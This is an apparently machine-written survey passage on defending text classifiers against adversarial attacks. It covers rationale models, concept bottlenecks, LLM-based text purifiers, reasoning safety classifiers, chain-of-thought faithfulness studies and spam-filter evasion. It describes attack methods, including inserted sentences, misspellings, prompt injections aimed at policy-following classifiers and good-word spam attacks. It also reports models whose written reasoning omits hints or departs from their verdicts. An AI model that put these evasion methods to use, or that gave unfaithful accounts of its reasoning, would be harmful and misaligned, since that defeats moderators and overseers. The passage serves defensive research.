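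Chen and colleagues describe rationale models as generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fell less. The case is weaker if robustness is judged by accuracy under attack. The rationale model then has a clear lead on beer reviews and FEVER, but a negligible one on MultiRC. On SQuAD, it starts ten points behind the full-text model and is still behind after the attack, so a smaller drop is of little use there.

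### When the selector is misled

On hotel reviews, the selector often failed to shield the predictor from added text. When Chen and colleagues inserted sentences such as "My car is dirty", the selector passed on the adjective 98.5% of the time if it was "dirty" or "clean", and about half the time if it was "old" or "new". It had learned to select words about cleanliness, as the task requires, but not to distinguish what those words described. The predictor then received "dirty" without much of the surrounding text that might have shown it was about a car.

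On beer reviews, by contrast, the selector picked "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. An attacker who knows the task's topic could presumably choose words closer to it.

On SQuAD, the rationale model's score also depended on where the added sentence was placed. It fell from 77.1% to 72.1% when the sentence came last and to 40.9% when it came first, a difference that averaging over both positions hides. Chen and colleagues suggest that the selector had learned to favour the positions where answers tend to appear in the training data.

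Chen and colleagues trained a second version of the selector on passages in which people had marked the relevant sentences, and this made it easier to mislead. The second version agreed with people more often about which sentences mattered, but it picked the attacker's sentence on 58.7% of MultiRC texts, compared with 35.8% for the first. Its scores also fell further under attack on all three tasks with such markings. Selectors are commonly judged by their agreement with people, and a developer who used that test would have chosen the more vulnerable version.

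A simple change to training helped more. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the selector to leave them out. On FEVER, the selector then picked the evidence and left out the attack in 65% of attacked passages, up from 32%. Accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, with almost no loss on clean text. Training with unrelated sentences thus helped the selector ignore attacks more often, even though the attacks were written to resemble the passages.

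A correct label doesn't guarantee a sound rationale. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that inserted text could make a model select meaningless words as its rationale while its label stayed the same, and that training the model to keep its labels under attack did not reliably prevent this.

### Naming the concepts first

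A concept bottleneck also has two stages, but what passes between them is a list of scores for concepts that people have named in advance. A first network f scores each concept from 0 to 1, and a second step g computes the label from the scores. The second step is often linear:

g(f(x)) = W f(x) + b

For restaurant reviews, the concepts might be good food and good service. Suppose the positive class's score exceeds the negative class's by 3 × food + 1 × service − 2. A review that scores 0.8 for food and 0.5 for service has a margin of 0.9, so it is labelled "positive". If the food score is wrong, an operator can correct it and immediately see how the label changes.

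The same simplicity makes the weakest point easy to calculate. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, gives a formula for the smallest change in the concept scores that moves a linear second step from label y to label t:

δ = m (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²

Here m is the lead of y over t, and w_y and w_t are the rows of weights for the two classes. In the restaurant example, δ lowers the food score by 0.27 and the service score by 0.09, which brings the lead to zero. Any larger change in that direction flips the label.

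Sridhar then trained a bottleneck with an extra loss term, −log(1 + ‖δ‖²), which rewards the model for needing larger changes. On photographs of 15 bird species, described by 312 concepts, the average size of δ rose from 0.46 to more than 4,200, while accuracy fell by at most 2.2%.

The larger figure, 4,200, can't be the smallest change that alters the label, because two lists of 312 scores between 0 and 1 are never more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If altering the label took a change of 4,200, no possible list of scores would do it, and the model would call every bird the same species. The training may still have helped, but this figure doesn't measure how much.

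Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a better controlled test in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, comparing an ordinary image classifier with a concept bottleneck built on the same kind of network. They produced the test pictures with an image generator, which let them shift the generator's input slightly at random or flip named attributes. They then counted how often each classifier changed its label.

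On 200 bird species, the bottleneck changed its label more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength of both kinds of change. After correction for multiple comparisons, however, only the difference for five flipped attributes was statistically significant. On a dataset with ten very different classes, both classifiers almost never changed their labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that readable concepts alone do not make a model robust, and that the result depends on how similar the classes are and which concepts the model uses.

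With only 15 concepts to describe 200 species, one wrong concept can easily change the predicted species. Some of the changed labels may also have been correct, because a bird with five attributes flipped could well belong to a different species.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflicting conclusions of earlier experiments to different definitions of robustness. Bottlenecks were more robust in experiments that counted changes in the final label, but the concept scores were unstable in experiments that measured those instead. Both results can hold for the same model, because a concept with little weight can change without affecting the label, though an operator who reads the concepts as evidence would still be misled.

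*Birds look like cars* (2025) reports that an adversary can manipulate the prototypes in an image model to make them misleading, but that this doesn't work on the original type of concept bottleneck, because its training is stricter. The training data contain a label for every concept, which ties each score to a meaning, but someone has to supply those labels.

All these results come from images and may not carry over to text. The basic weakness should, however, because a neural network would still convert the words to concepts. If "first-class" caused that network to produce a wrongly low score for good food, the operator would see the score and exactly how the label "negative" followed correctly from it.

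### Training on changes that people can read

The other way to make a defence more readable is to start with an ordinary classifier and make its training easier to follow. In the common form of adversarial training that works on embeddings, each word moves by

d = −ε g / ‖g‖, with g = ∇ log p(y|x)

which is the direction that most quickly lowers the probability of the correct label y. The result rarely matches a real word, so a developer can't read it.

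Sato and colleagues (2018) restricted these movements. For each word, they took the directions u₁ to u_K that lead to its K nearest neighbours among the embeddings, and allowed only combinations of them:

d = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_K u_K

A developer can then take the word with the largest α as the one the attack is moving towards. This is only approximate, because the movement mixes several neighbouring words and a negative α points away from a word.

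Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, allow only one neighbour. They compute the unrestricted movement r, find the neighbour direction u* closest to it, and keep only the part of r that lies along u*:

r̂ = (r · u*) u*

Suppose the unrestricted movement r for "excellent" is (0.6, 0.8) in a two-dimensional embedding space. The direction u is (0.8, 0.6) for "first-class" and (0, 1) for "superb". The products r · u are 0.96 and 0.80, so the method chooses "first-class", and the new movement is 0.96 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.77, 0.58). The developer can read this as a push from "excellent" towards "first-class". The method also drops the smallest movements in each text, so that only a few words change.

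Barham and Feizi measured the perplexity of the altered reviews to check whether they still resembled natural ones. The original IMDB reviews scored 117.9. Unrestricted movements raised this to 122.5. The method of Sato and colleagues, the first attempt at readable changes, raised it to 123.9, so its text was less natural than text produced with no restriction. With a single neighbour and fewer changed words, perplexity was 119.0.

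Both methods do not always produce real word substitutions, because a word pushed towards "first-class" can stop partway, at a point that matches neither word. Both also come from work that uses adversarial training mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Barham and Feizi report little or no loss of that improvement, but this does not show that the classifier withstands TextFooler attacks.

A model trained with readable changes is not itself readable. A developer could keep a log showing that training pushed "excellent" towards "first-class" 400 times. But each push adjusts weights throughout the network, so the developer can't tell from the log whether the model learned that the two words are interchangeable or whether it will handle "top-notch".

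Yoo and Qi tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to explain. They used a standard explanation method to rank the words in a text by importance, then measured how much the model's confidence fell when the top-ranked words were removed. A larger fall suggests that the ranking found words the model used. They report that training on their A2T attack can improve this score. The improvement applies only to explanations of single decisions, and the model's overall rule remains as unreadable as before. A better score is also ambiguous for a defence, because confidence falls further when a model relies on fewer words, which may make it easier to attack.

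### Finding the weights behind the errors

*I-GUARD* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) applies word-importance methods to the model's weights to find those that contribute most to errors on attacked text, then retrains only the parts of the model that contain them. The attacks are misspellings common on social media, either phonetic ("climate changee") or with digits in place of letters ("w4rming").

1. Attack the training texts, and collect 200 that the model labels correctly in the original but wrongly once altered.
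2. Set a random 25% of the weights to zero, run the model on a text, and credit each weight ω with |∂L/∂ω| · |ω|, where L is the loss. Repeat this ten times for each text.
3. Do this separately for the original and altered texts, and subtract the original scores from the altered ones. A large difference marks a weight that matters more when the model is being fooled.
4. Take the weights with the largest differences, between 50 and 300 of them, and find the blocks of the network they belong to.
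5. Retrain those blocks on a mixture of original and altered texts, and freeze the rest.

Mamta and Cocarascu describe the scores as Shapley values, but the second step only estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were removed.

The table shows accuracy for BERT models on three tasks. The climate task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, and the Hinglish task is to label the sentiment of posts that mix Hindi and English.

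| Task and attack | Measure | Undefended | Adversarial training | I-Guard | Weights retrained by I-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate claims, phonetic | Original text | 71.6% | 71.4% | 69.3% | 21.8% |
| | Attacked text | 51.2% | 75.2% | 69.8% | |
| Climate claims, digits | Original text | 71.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% | 26.1% |
| | Attacked text | 49.9% | 76.9% | 74.8% | |
| Hinglish, phonetic | Original text | 67.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 29.0% |
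| | Attacked text | 40.5% | 60.4% | 56.3% | |
| Hinglish, digits | Original text | 67.3% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 27.7% |
| | Attacked text | 40.3% | 72.2% | 67.1% | |
| Hateful tweets, phonetic | Original text | 90.3% | 89.5% | 90.2% | 7.2% |
| | Attacked text | 71.6% | 90.8% | 90.8% | |

I-Guard recovers most of the lost accuracy and usually keeps slightly more accuracy on original text than adversarial training. Adversarial training protects better by 2 to 5 points on the first two tasks, and the two methods protect equally well on the tweets.

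Some defended models score higher on attacked text than on original text. This would be unlikely if the attacks had been tailored to those models, so Mamta and Cocarascu probably generated the attacked texts once, against the undefended model, and reused them. If so, the scores show that I-Guard handles the misspellings that fooled the undefended model, and a new attack on the retrained model might reduce accuracy more. I-Guard also helped against other kinds of typo, raising accuracy on climate claims with deleted, inserted or repeated letters from about 50% to between 66% and 69%.

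It is less clear that finding the right weights matters much. As a control, Mamta and Cocarascu retrained a random 30% of the weights on the same mixture of texts. On Hinglish posts with digits, this raised accuracy under attack from 40.3% to 63.0%, compared with 67.1% for I-Guard. About 85% of I-Guard's improvement therefore came from retraining on attacked text, regardless of which weights changed. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy under attack to 63.3% but lowered accuracy on original text to 63.6%.

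I-Guard's selection of weights looks more impressive when it is very small. For phonetic attacks on climate claims, starting from the top 50 weights led I-Guard to retrain only 0.016% of the model, or roughly 18,000 weights. Accuracy on attacked text still reached 68.5%, close to the 69.8% I-Guard achieved when retraining more than a thousand times as many. Retraining an equally small random set would show whether I-Guard's choice of weights matters.

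I-Guard gives developers a list of the blocks it changed, which adversarial training doesn't provide. The list could help them limit side effects or undo a repair. But they can't tell from it what the blocks compute or why they failed on "w4rming", and the retrained weights are as hard to interpret as the old ones.

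## Language models that explain their own corrections

A general-purpose language model can correct a suspicious text and explain its reasons in ordinary prose. The explanation is far easier to read than I-Guard's list of retrained blocks, but it is harder to establish whether it faithfully reflects how the model made the correction.

### Asking a language model to undo an attack

The rewriter ATINTER needed training on attacked texts. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) avoids this by prompting a large language model to rewrite the attacked text so that it keeps a similar meaning but gets the right label. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (Lin, Tanaka and Zhao, 2024) introduces a similar method, LLAMOS. Its prompt describes the classification task, states that some sentences may be attacks, and instructs the model to undo the attacks and leave ordinary sentences unchanged. Six lines of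 guidance follow, such as "Correct any clear spelling errors" and "Eliminate redundant symbols". The model returns only the new sentence and does not explain its changes.

Lin and colleagues tested LLAMOS against PromptAttack, in which a language model attacks by following one of nine instructions, such as replacing at most two words with synonyms. The ensemble version tries several instructions and keeps the result most likely to fool the classifier, and a few-shot version also shows the attacking model some examples. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, LLAMOS cut the average attack success rate over six tasks from 42.25% to 13.22%, and from 48.81% to 19.42% for the few-shot version.

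An operator can read and edit the whole prompt, but the prompt does not fully determine what the model does. In one test, the attacker added ":(" to the end of a favourable review. LLAMOS left it there even though its guidance already told it to remove redundant symbols, a failure nobody could have predicted by reading the prompt. After Lin and colleagues added a more specific instruction, accuracy against the few-shot version of this attack rose from 66.4% to 92.2%.

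### ExplainableGuard's four levels

Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *ExplainableGuard*, ask the model for reasons as well. They use DeepSeek-Reasoner, a language model that writes a chain of thought (step-by-step working) before it answers. For a text T, the defence D returns four outputs:

D(T) = (T_clean, E, is_adv, R)

T_clean is the repaired text, E a short explanation, is_adv a yes-or-no verdict on whether T is adversarial, and R the full reasoning. The prompt takes the model through four levels of analysis:

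- Characters: typos, digits in place of letters, and look-alike or invisible characters
- Words: unusual synonyms and suspicious insertions or deletions
- Structure: odd sentence structure and commands hidden in the text
- Meaning: subtle shifts in meaning and indirect attempts to give the model instructions

In one test, an attacker added "unfortunately" to the end of a sentence praising the director Sam Mendes. ExplainableGuard deleted "unfortunately" and explained that the word had added negativity to an otherwise positive statement.

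The table gives attack success rates with GPT-3.5 as the target model. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing. The table includes LLAMOS results only where the attack success rates without a defence match those for ExplainableGuard.

| Dataset and attack | Undefended | ExplainableGuard | LLAMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ensemble | 56.00% | 40.89% | 23.77% |
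| SST-2, few-shot ensemble | 75.23% | 48.61% | 48.94% |
| RTE, ensemble | 34.30% | 13.18% | 8.91% |
| RTE, few-shot ensemble | 36.12% | 10.32% | 9.58% |
| QQP (sample), ensemble | 21.50% | 18.57% | – |
| QQP (sample), few-shot ensemble | 17.26% | 14.01% | – |
| IMDB, ensemble | 38.71% | 30.11% | – |

On the three short-text datasets, ExplainableGuard reduced the ensemble attack's average success rate from 37.27% to 24.21% and the few-shot version's from 42.87% to 24.31%. Most of the reduction came from SST-2 and RTE. On QQP and IMDB, about four in five previously successful attacks still worked.

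The only baseline Guan and colleagues ran was no defence, though they acknowledge that LLAMOS does better than ExplainableGuard on some tests. LLAMOS's lead doesn't show that explanations weaken a defence, because the two systems use different language models and prompts. A fairer comparison would use the version of ExplainableGuard without step-by-step reasoning that they built for their human study, but they did not report its attack success rates.

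The ExplainableGuard study also never measured clean accuracy or the false alarm rate. All its published success rates are for attacked texts, so nobody knows how often ExplainableGuard edits an unattacked review and changes its label. LLAMOS has the same gap, since Lin and colleagues report clean accuracy only with the defence switched off.

Repairs may be less faithful to the original when texts are long. Guan and colleagues compared repaired texts with the originals using BLEU, a measure of shared words and word pairs that runs from 0 to 1. Short texts scored 0.81 to 0.89, but IMDB reviews scored only 0.62, even though the calculation included only successful repairs. Some of the differences may be harmless changes to capital letters and punctuation.

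### Forty rated explanations

Two annotators rated the explanations for 40 attacked texts, ten from each dataset. For each text they saw the attacked version, the repair and an explanation, once from the full system and once from the version without step-by-step reasoning.

| Rating | Without step-by-step reasoning | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity (out of 5) | 2.99 | 4.09 |
| Specificity (out of 5) | 3.02 | 3.92 |
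| Usefulness against similar attacks (out of 5) | 2.89 | 3.50 |
| Conciseness (out of 5) | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Would trust it on similar inputs | 42.5% | 72.5% |

The last row counts a text as a "yes" if either annotator said yes. The full system got a yes on 29 of the 40 texts, so between 29 and 58 of the 80 individual answers were yes, or 36% to 72.5%. For the other version, the range is 21% to 42.5%. Because the ranges overlap, the published percentages don't show how much more willing individual annotators were to deploy the full system.

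All 40 texts were successful defences, so the annotators never saw a persuasive explanation of a failed repair. Such explanations could do the most harm, because people often follow explanations of wrong answers. Guan and colleagues recognise that explanations of failures need testing too. Both versions also gave explanations, so the study can't show whether people trust a repaired text more when it comes with an explanation.

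### "Hate" or "love"

One successful repair was to a long IMDB review that calls a film about child abuse "really sad, and touching". The reviewer complains that the ending is unbelievable, and the attacked version finishes "But, except for that, I hate the movie." ExplainableGuard changed "hate" to "love", with the explanation that "hate" was an adversarial substitution that contradicted the positive context.

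This is a good guess, because "except for that" makes little sense before "I hate the movie". But people also write such sentences, sarcastically or by mistake. The defence receives only the text, so it cannot distinguish a "hate" that the reviewer typed from one that an attacker inserted, and its explanation would sound equally convincing in both cases.

The guess is right more often when attacks are more common. Suppose attackers have altered 1,000 of a million reviews, and one in ten of those contains a contradiction like this one, as does one in 10,000 of the other reviews. Attackers and honest writers would then each account for about 100 contradictions. A defence that "restores" all 200 would reverse the opinions of about 100 people who meant what they wrote or would have corrected it differently.

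Lin and colleagues describe the same problem from the other side. An attacker inserted "not" into "it's a charming and often affecting journey" and added a meaningless username. LLAMOS removed the username but kept "not", and the classifier labelled the sentence negative. They explain that the defender, unlike the attacker, does not know the original label. The classifier was arguably right, since the altered sentence is a criticism.

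Two of ExplainableGuard's other published explanations give doubtful reasons for good corrections. It changed "gurl" to "girl" and explained that the misspelling was probably meant to get past child safety filters, but the attack was on a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. An operator who trusted this explanation might look for someone trying to evade child protection rules. It also changed "gaol" to "goal" and called the words homophones, although "gaol" is pronounced "jail".

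### Classifiers that read a written policy

Safety classifiers do a related task, deciding whether a text breaks a rule, and some now accept the rule in plain language. In October 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. An operator supplies a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about the policy before it labels the text. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

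OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with other OpenAI models, including an internal one called Safety Reasoner.

| Model | All policies labelled correctly | F1, OpenAI moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
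| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no safeguard training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column understates how accurately the model assigns individual labels, because the model receives several policies at once and a text counts as correct only if every label is right. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that got 86% of individual labels right would score about 47%.

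OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the gpt-oss-safeguard models, and that reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on everything a platform hosts. Internally, it uses small classifiers to choose which texts to examine with a reasoning model. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model needs a data-centre processor, according to its download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models where explainable labels matter more than speed. *AdaGuard* (2026) nearly matches the 20b model, with an F1 of 90.3 against 90.5. It has 4 billion parameters and decides for each input whether to reason, but its latency of 7.45 seconds is slow for live chat.

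These scores measure how well the models recognise harmful content, and OpenAI did not test the models on synonym swaps. A classifier that follows written instructions also has a weakness that BERT lacks, because the attacker's text can contain instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, users tried to make the models write "access granted" when their instructions forbade it. The 120b model resisted 72.8% of the time and the 20b model 51.2%. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which the models are not intended for, so the rates may differ when they classify texts.

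### Whether the reasoning affects the verdict

If a classifier reaches the same verdicts without its written reasoning, the reasoning may be only a justification. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained one small Llama model in two ways on the same 127,465 examples. The version that wrote its reasoning before the verdict scored an average F1 of 81.35, compared with 81.42 for the version that gave only the verdict. A separate BERT-type classifier scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation used by a reasoning model.

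Na also made a reasoning model rewrite its reasoning several times, and the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. This is weak evidence that the reasoning didn't affect the verdict, since sound reasoning that did affect it should also lead to the same answer each time. Stronger evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Its average confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the model had decided before it wrote its reasons, though the average could also stay the same if confidence rose for some texts and fell for others.

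*AdaGuard*, by contrast, reports that reasoning improves verdicts on balance. The two results may be compatible, because Na tested short, standard moderation tasks and expects reasoning to help more with complicated policies that require several steps. Finding a typo is more like the short tasks, while deciding whether "hate" fits the rest of a long review may be more like applying a complicated policy.

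Sometimes a model's reasoning contradicts its verdict. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, found safety classifiers that identified a harmful request in their reasoning and then labelled it safe, and others that reasoned that a text was acceptable and then blocked it. To train a model to avoid both errors, they had a teacher model write examples of reasoning and kept those in which the policy supported the reasoning and the reasoning supported the verdict.

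The training made reasoning and verdicts more consistent and raised accuracy slightly, but consistency does not show that the stated reasoning produced the verdict. The teacher model already knew the correct verdict when it wrote each example, so the classifier learned from reasons written to fit a known answer. An operator who reads the output can catch a contradiction, but an after-the-fact justification would pass the same check.

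*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) goes further with a classifier that decides without writing any reasoning and reconstructs a written version only on request. The reconstructions closely resemble the reasoning of the teacher model used to train the classifier, with a similarity of 0.83 to 0.89. This shows that the classifier can imitate the teacher's writing, but not that the reconstructions describe how the classifier reached its own decision.

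### Testing whether written reasons are faithful

In the most common test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. When Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

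Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 answers that switched to the hinted option. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these answers, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Two of the models are closely related to those discussed above. DeepSeek-R1 is the model that Guan and colleagues cite for DeepSeek-Reasoner, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b is a further-trained version of GPT-OSS-120B.

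| Share of switched answers that acknowledge the hint | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 84.9% |
| In the reasoning, judged by keywords and three other models | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| In the reasoning, keywords only | 95.5% | 93.0% |
| In the final answer, keywords only | 72.5% | 0.0% |

The first two rows differ by up to 20 points, so the result depends heavily on who judges. Young also used more explicit hints than Chen, Benton and colleagues, which may be why DeepSeek-R1 did so much better than before. Acknowledgement rates were lowest for hints that put social pressure on the model. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint only 16.7% of the time when told it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

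The last row matters most for defences. GPT-OSS-120B often mentioned the hint in its reasoning but never in its final answer. ExplainableGuard also produces long reasoning, R, and a short explanation, E, and a busy operator will mostly read E. Its prompt may also act as a hint, because a model told to look for attacks could mistake a harmless text for one and cite a typo as evidence.

Written reasoning seems to be least informative on easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of the same two models from their internal numbers. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes predicted the answer well before the written reasoning revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, this gap was smaller, especially for DeepSeek-R1. If this carries over to text repair, a model that corrects "gurl" has probably settled on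 "girl" long before it finishes its four levels of analysis.

Other experiments are more favourable to explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They showed five other models an answer and asked them to predict the answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. The score is

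(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 76%, for example, the score is 6/30, or 20%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the score ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some real information about that model. However, 5 to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

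The experiment closest to text attacks used film reviews. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to label a review, then make the smallest edit that would flip their own label. An edit counts as faithful if the model's label does flip. Each doubling in model size raised faithfulness by about 12 percentage points.

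When Kalyvas and colleagues prompted the models to identify the key evidence before making the edit, the edits more closely matched the words that people had marked as important but flipped the label less often. The prompt had improved how the explanations looked but made them less accurate descriptions of the model. ExplainableGuard's prompt also imposes a sequence of steps that resembles human analysis, so it could have raised the ratings for clarity while making the explanations less accurate.

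### What the operator can check

ExplainableGuard is therefore only partly transparent. An operator can read its prompt, but the ":(" that LLAMOS left in place shows that a model may not follow its instructions. The operator can also compare the text before and after the repair to see what changed, but ATINTER and LLAMOS allow this too, without giving reasons. ExplainableGuard adds an explanation, but Guan and colleagues did not test whether it is faithful. Developers of reasoning-based safety classifiers generally don't analyse the faithfulness of their explanations either, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026).

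Such tests would not be difficult to run. A developer could delete "unfortunately" from the Sam Mendes review, as with "first-class" in the restaurant review, and see whether ExplainableGuard still flags it. The method in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests also inserting an error into the reasoning to see whether it affects what the model writes next. If the model still changes "hate" to "love" after a developer edits its reasoning to say that "hate" was the reviewer's own word, the reasoning did not control the repair. Developers with access to the model's weights can also examine its internal computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this to find where written reasoning departs from that computation.

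Passing these tests would show that the repair depended on the reasons, but not that the reasons were true. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy it was given. A moderator who has to justify a removal should therefore check the cited rule against the policy and the quoted words against the post, and leave out any claim about the writer's motive that neither supports.

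## Whether showing the mechanism helps the attacker

A moderator who can see that "first-class" set off an alarm can judge the alarm better, but a spammer who sees the same evidence can choose another word. This is the main argument for keeping a defence secret, and it depends on three claims:

1. Attackers would not otherwise learn how the defence works.
2. Attackers who know how it works can avoid it.
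3. The defender cannot change it quickly enough to make up for this.

How much the attacker gains depends largely on what the defender shows. An attacker learns less from a published method, such as "replace rare words", than from the word counts and thresholds of a working filter. Word scores for the attacker's own message may help even more, because the attacker no longer has to search for the important words.

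### Kerckhoffs's principle

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs answered the secrecy argument in 1883 by arguing that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. A key is short and easy to replace, but replacing a cipher requires new equipment or software for everyone who uses it.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, but accept smaller secrets if the defender can easily replace them after a leak and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. RanMASK meets both conditions because it draws new random masks for every text, so an attacker may know what share of the words it hides but not which ones it will hide next. The alarm threshold in FGWS meets only the first condition.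 A defender can change it in seconds, but an attacker who sees which messages set off alarms can narrow down its value by trial and error.

Most learned defences have no equivalent of a secret key, because their weights are expensive to replace and every answer the model gives reveals a little about them. Some researchers have tried to add a key to image classifiers. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defence with a public algorithm and a secret key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before classification, but the defender has to retrain the model to change the key.

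The comparison with cryptography has another limit. People trust public ciphers because they have withstood years of attempts to break them, whereas Carlini and colleagues report that most papers proposing defences against adversarial examples quickly turn out to be wrong. Publishing a weak defence helps people find its faults sooner but doesn't fix them.

### What happened to readable spam filters

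Spam filters put the first two claims to the test about twenty years ago. A naive Bayes filter learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and scores a message by

score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(w|spam) / P(w|legit)]

where the sum has one term for each word w. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Anyone who reads this rule can see that adding words typical of legitimate mail lowers the score.

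The programmer Paul Graham published a method of this kind in 2002. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), he wrote that spammers had begun to design messages to get past such filters, but that his own filtering rate was still over 99.7%. He had argued that the most useful words for a spammer would be the names of a recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which differ for each person. The method was public but each user's word counts were not, which would have made the filters harder to evade.

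In two attacks on the open-source filter POPFile, knowing how the filter worked was of little use until the attacker could also learn which messages got through. Graham-Cumming presented the attacks in 2004 and describes them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In the first, he added random words to spam without any feedback, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he used a remote image in each message to detect whether it had arrived, and another filter to learn which added words had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through. He considered this attack impractical, and blocking remote images stops it.

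Filters that serve many users lose the protection of private word counts. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights but learn them differently. Some of the simulated attackers had no access to the filter and chose words common in public collections of English but rare in spam. Others had black-box access and used test messages to find good words.

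The table shows how many words an attacker had to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| What the attacker has | Naive Bayes, words added | Naive Bayes, queries | Maximum entropy, words added | Maximum entropy, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public word lists | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Filter's answers, quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Filter's answers, thorough search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |
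| All the weights | At least 8 | 0 | At least 2 | 0 |

The last row is a lower bound on the number of added words needed, calculated from the published range of weights. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that added words totalling −1 would get the median blocked message through. The most negative weight was −0.1329 for naive Bayes and −0.6346 for maximum entropy, so an attacker would need at least eight words against naive Bayes and two against maximum entropy. The real numbers are probably higher, because some of the extreme weights may belong to message headers rather than words.

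These results weaken the first claim, since an attacker could build a working word list without seeing the filter. They partly support the second, because an attacker with the weights could skip more than 60,000 queries. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but suggest that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a small service better than a large one.

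A defender could try to make queries less informative by sometimes giving wrong answers. Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker can repeat each query and average the results. For example, if a filter answers wrongly 20% of the time at random, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 6% of the time. The deliberate mistakes also hurt ordinary users.

*Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, gives efficient methods for learning enough about a hidden linear classifier to attack it. Networks that nobody can interpret are also vulnerable. TextFooler, for example, fooled BERT using only BERT's outputs. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the detector, because its code is often public and they may be able to infer or steal the rest.

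### Whether the defender can respond in time

Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. Before retraining, their attacks reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 99.9%. They then retrained the filters on data that included attacked messages, giving those messages extra weight. The new filters blocked almost exactly as much attacked spam as the originals had blocked without an attack, and sometimes slightly more.

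But the attackers in this test kept using their old word lists. A spammer could query the retrained filter to find new words, so the result depends on whether the spammer or the defender works faster. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" it will be the defender.

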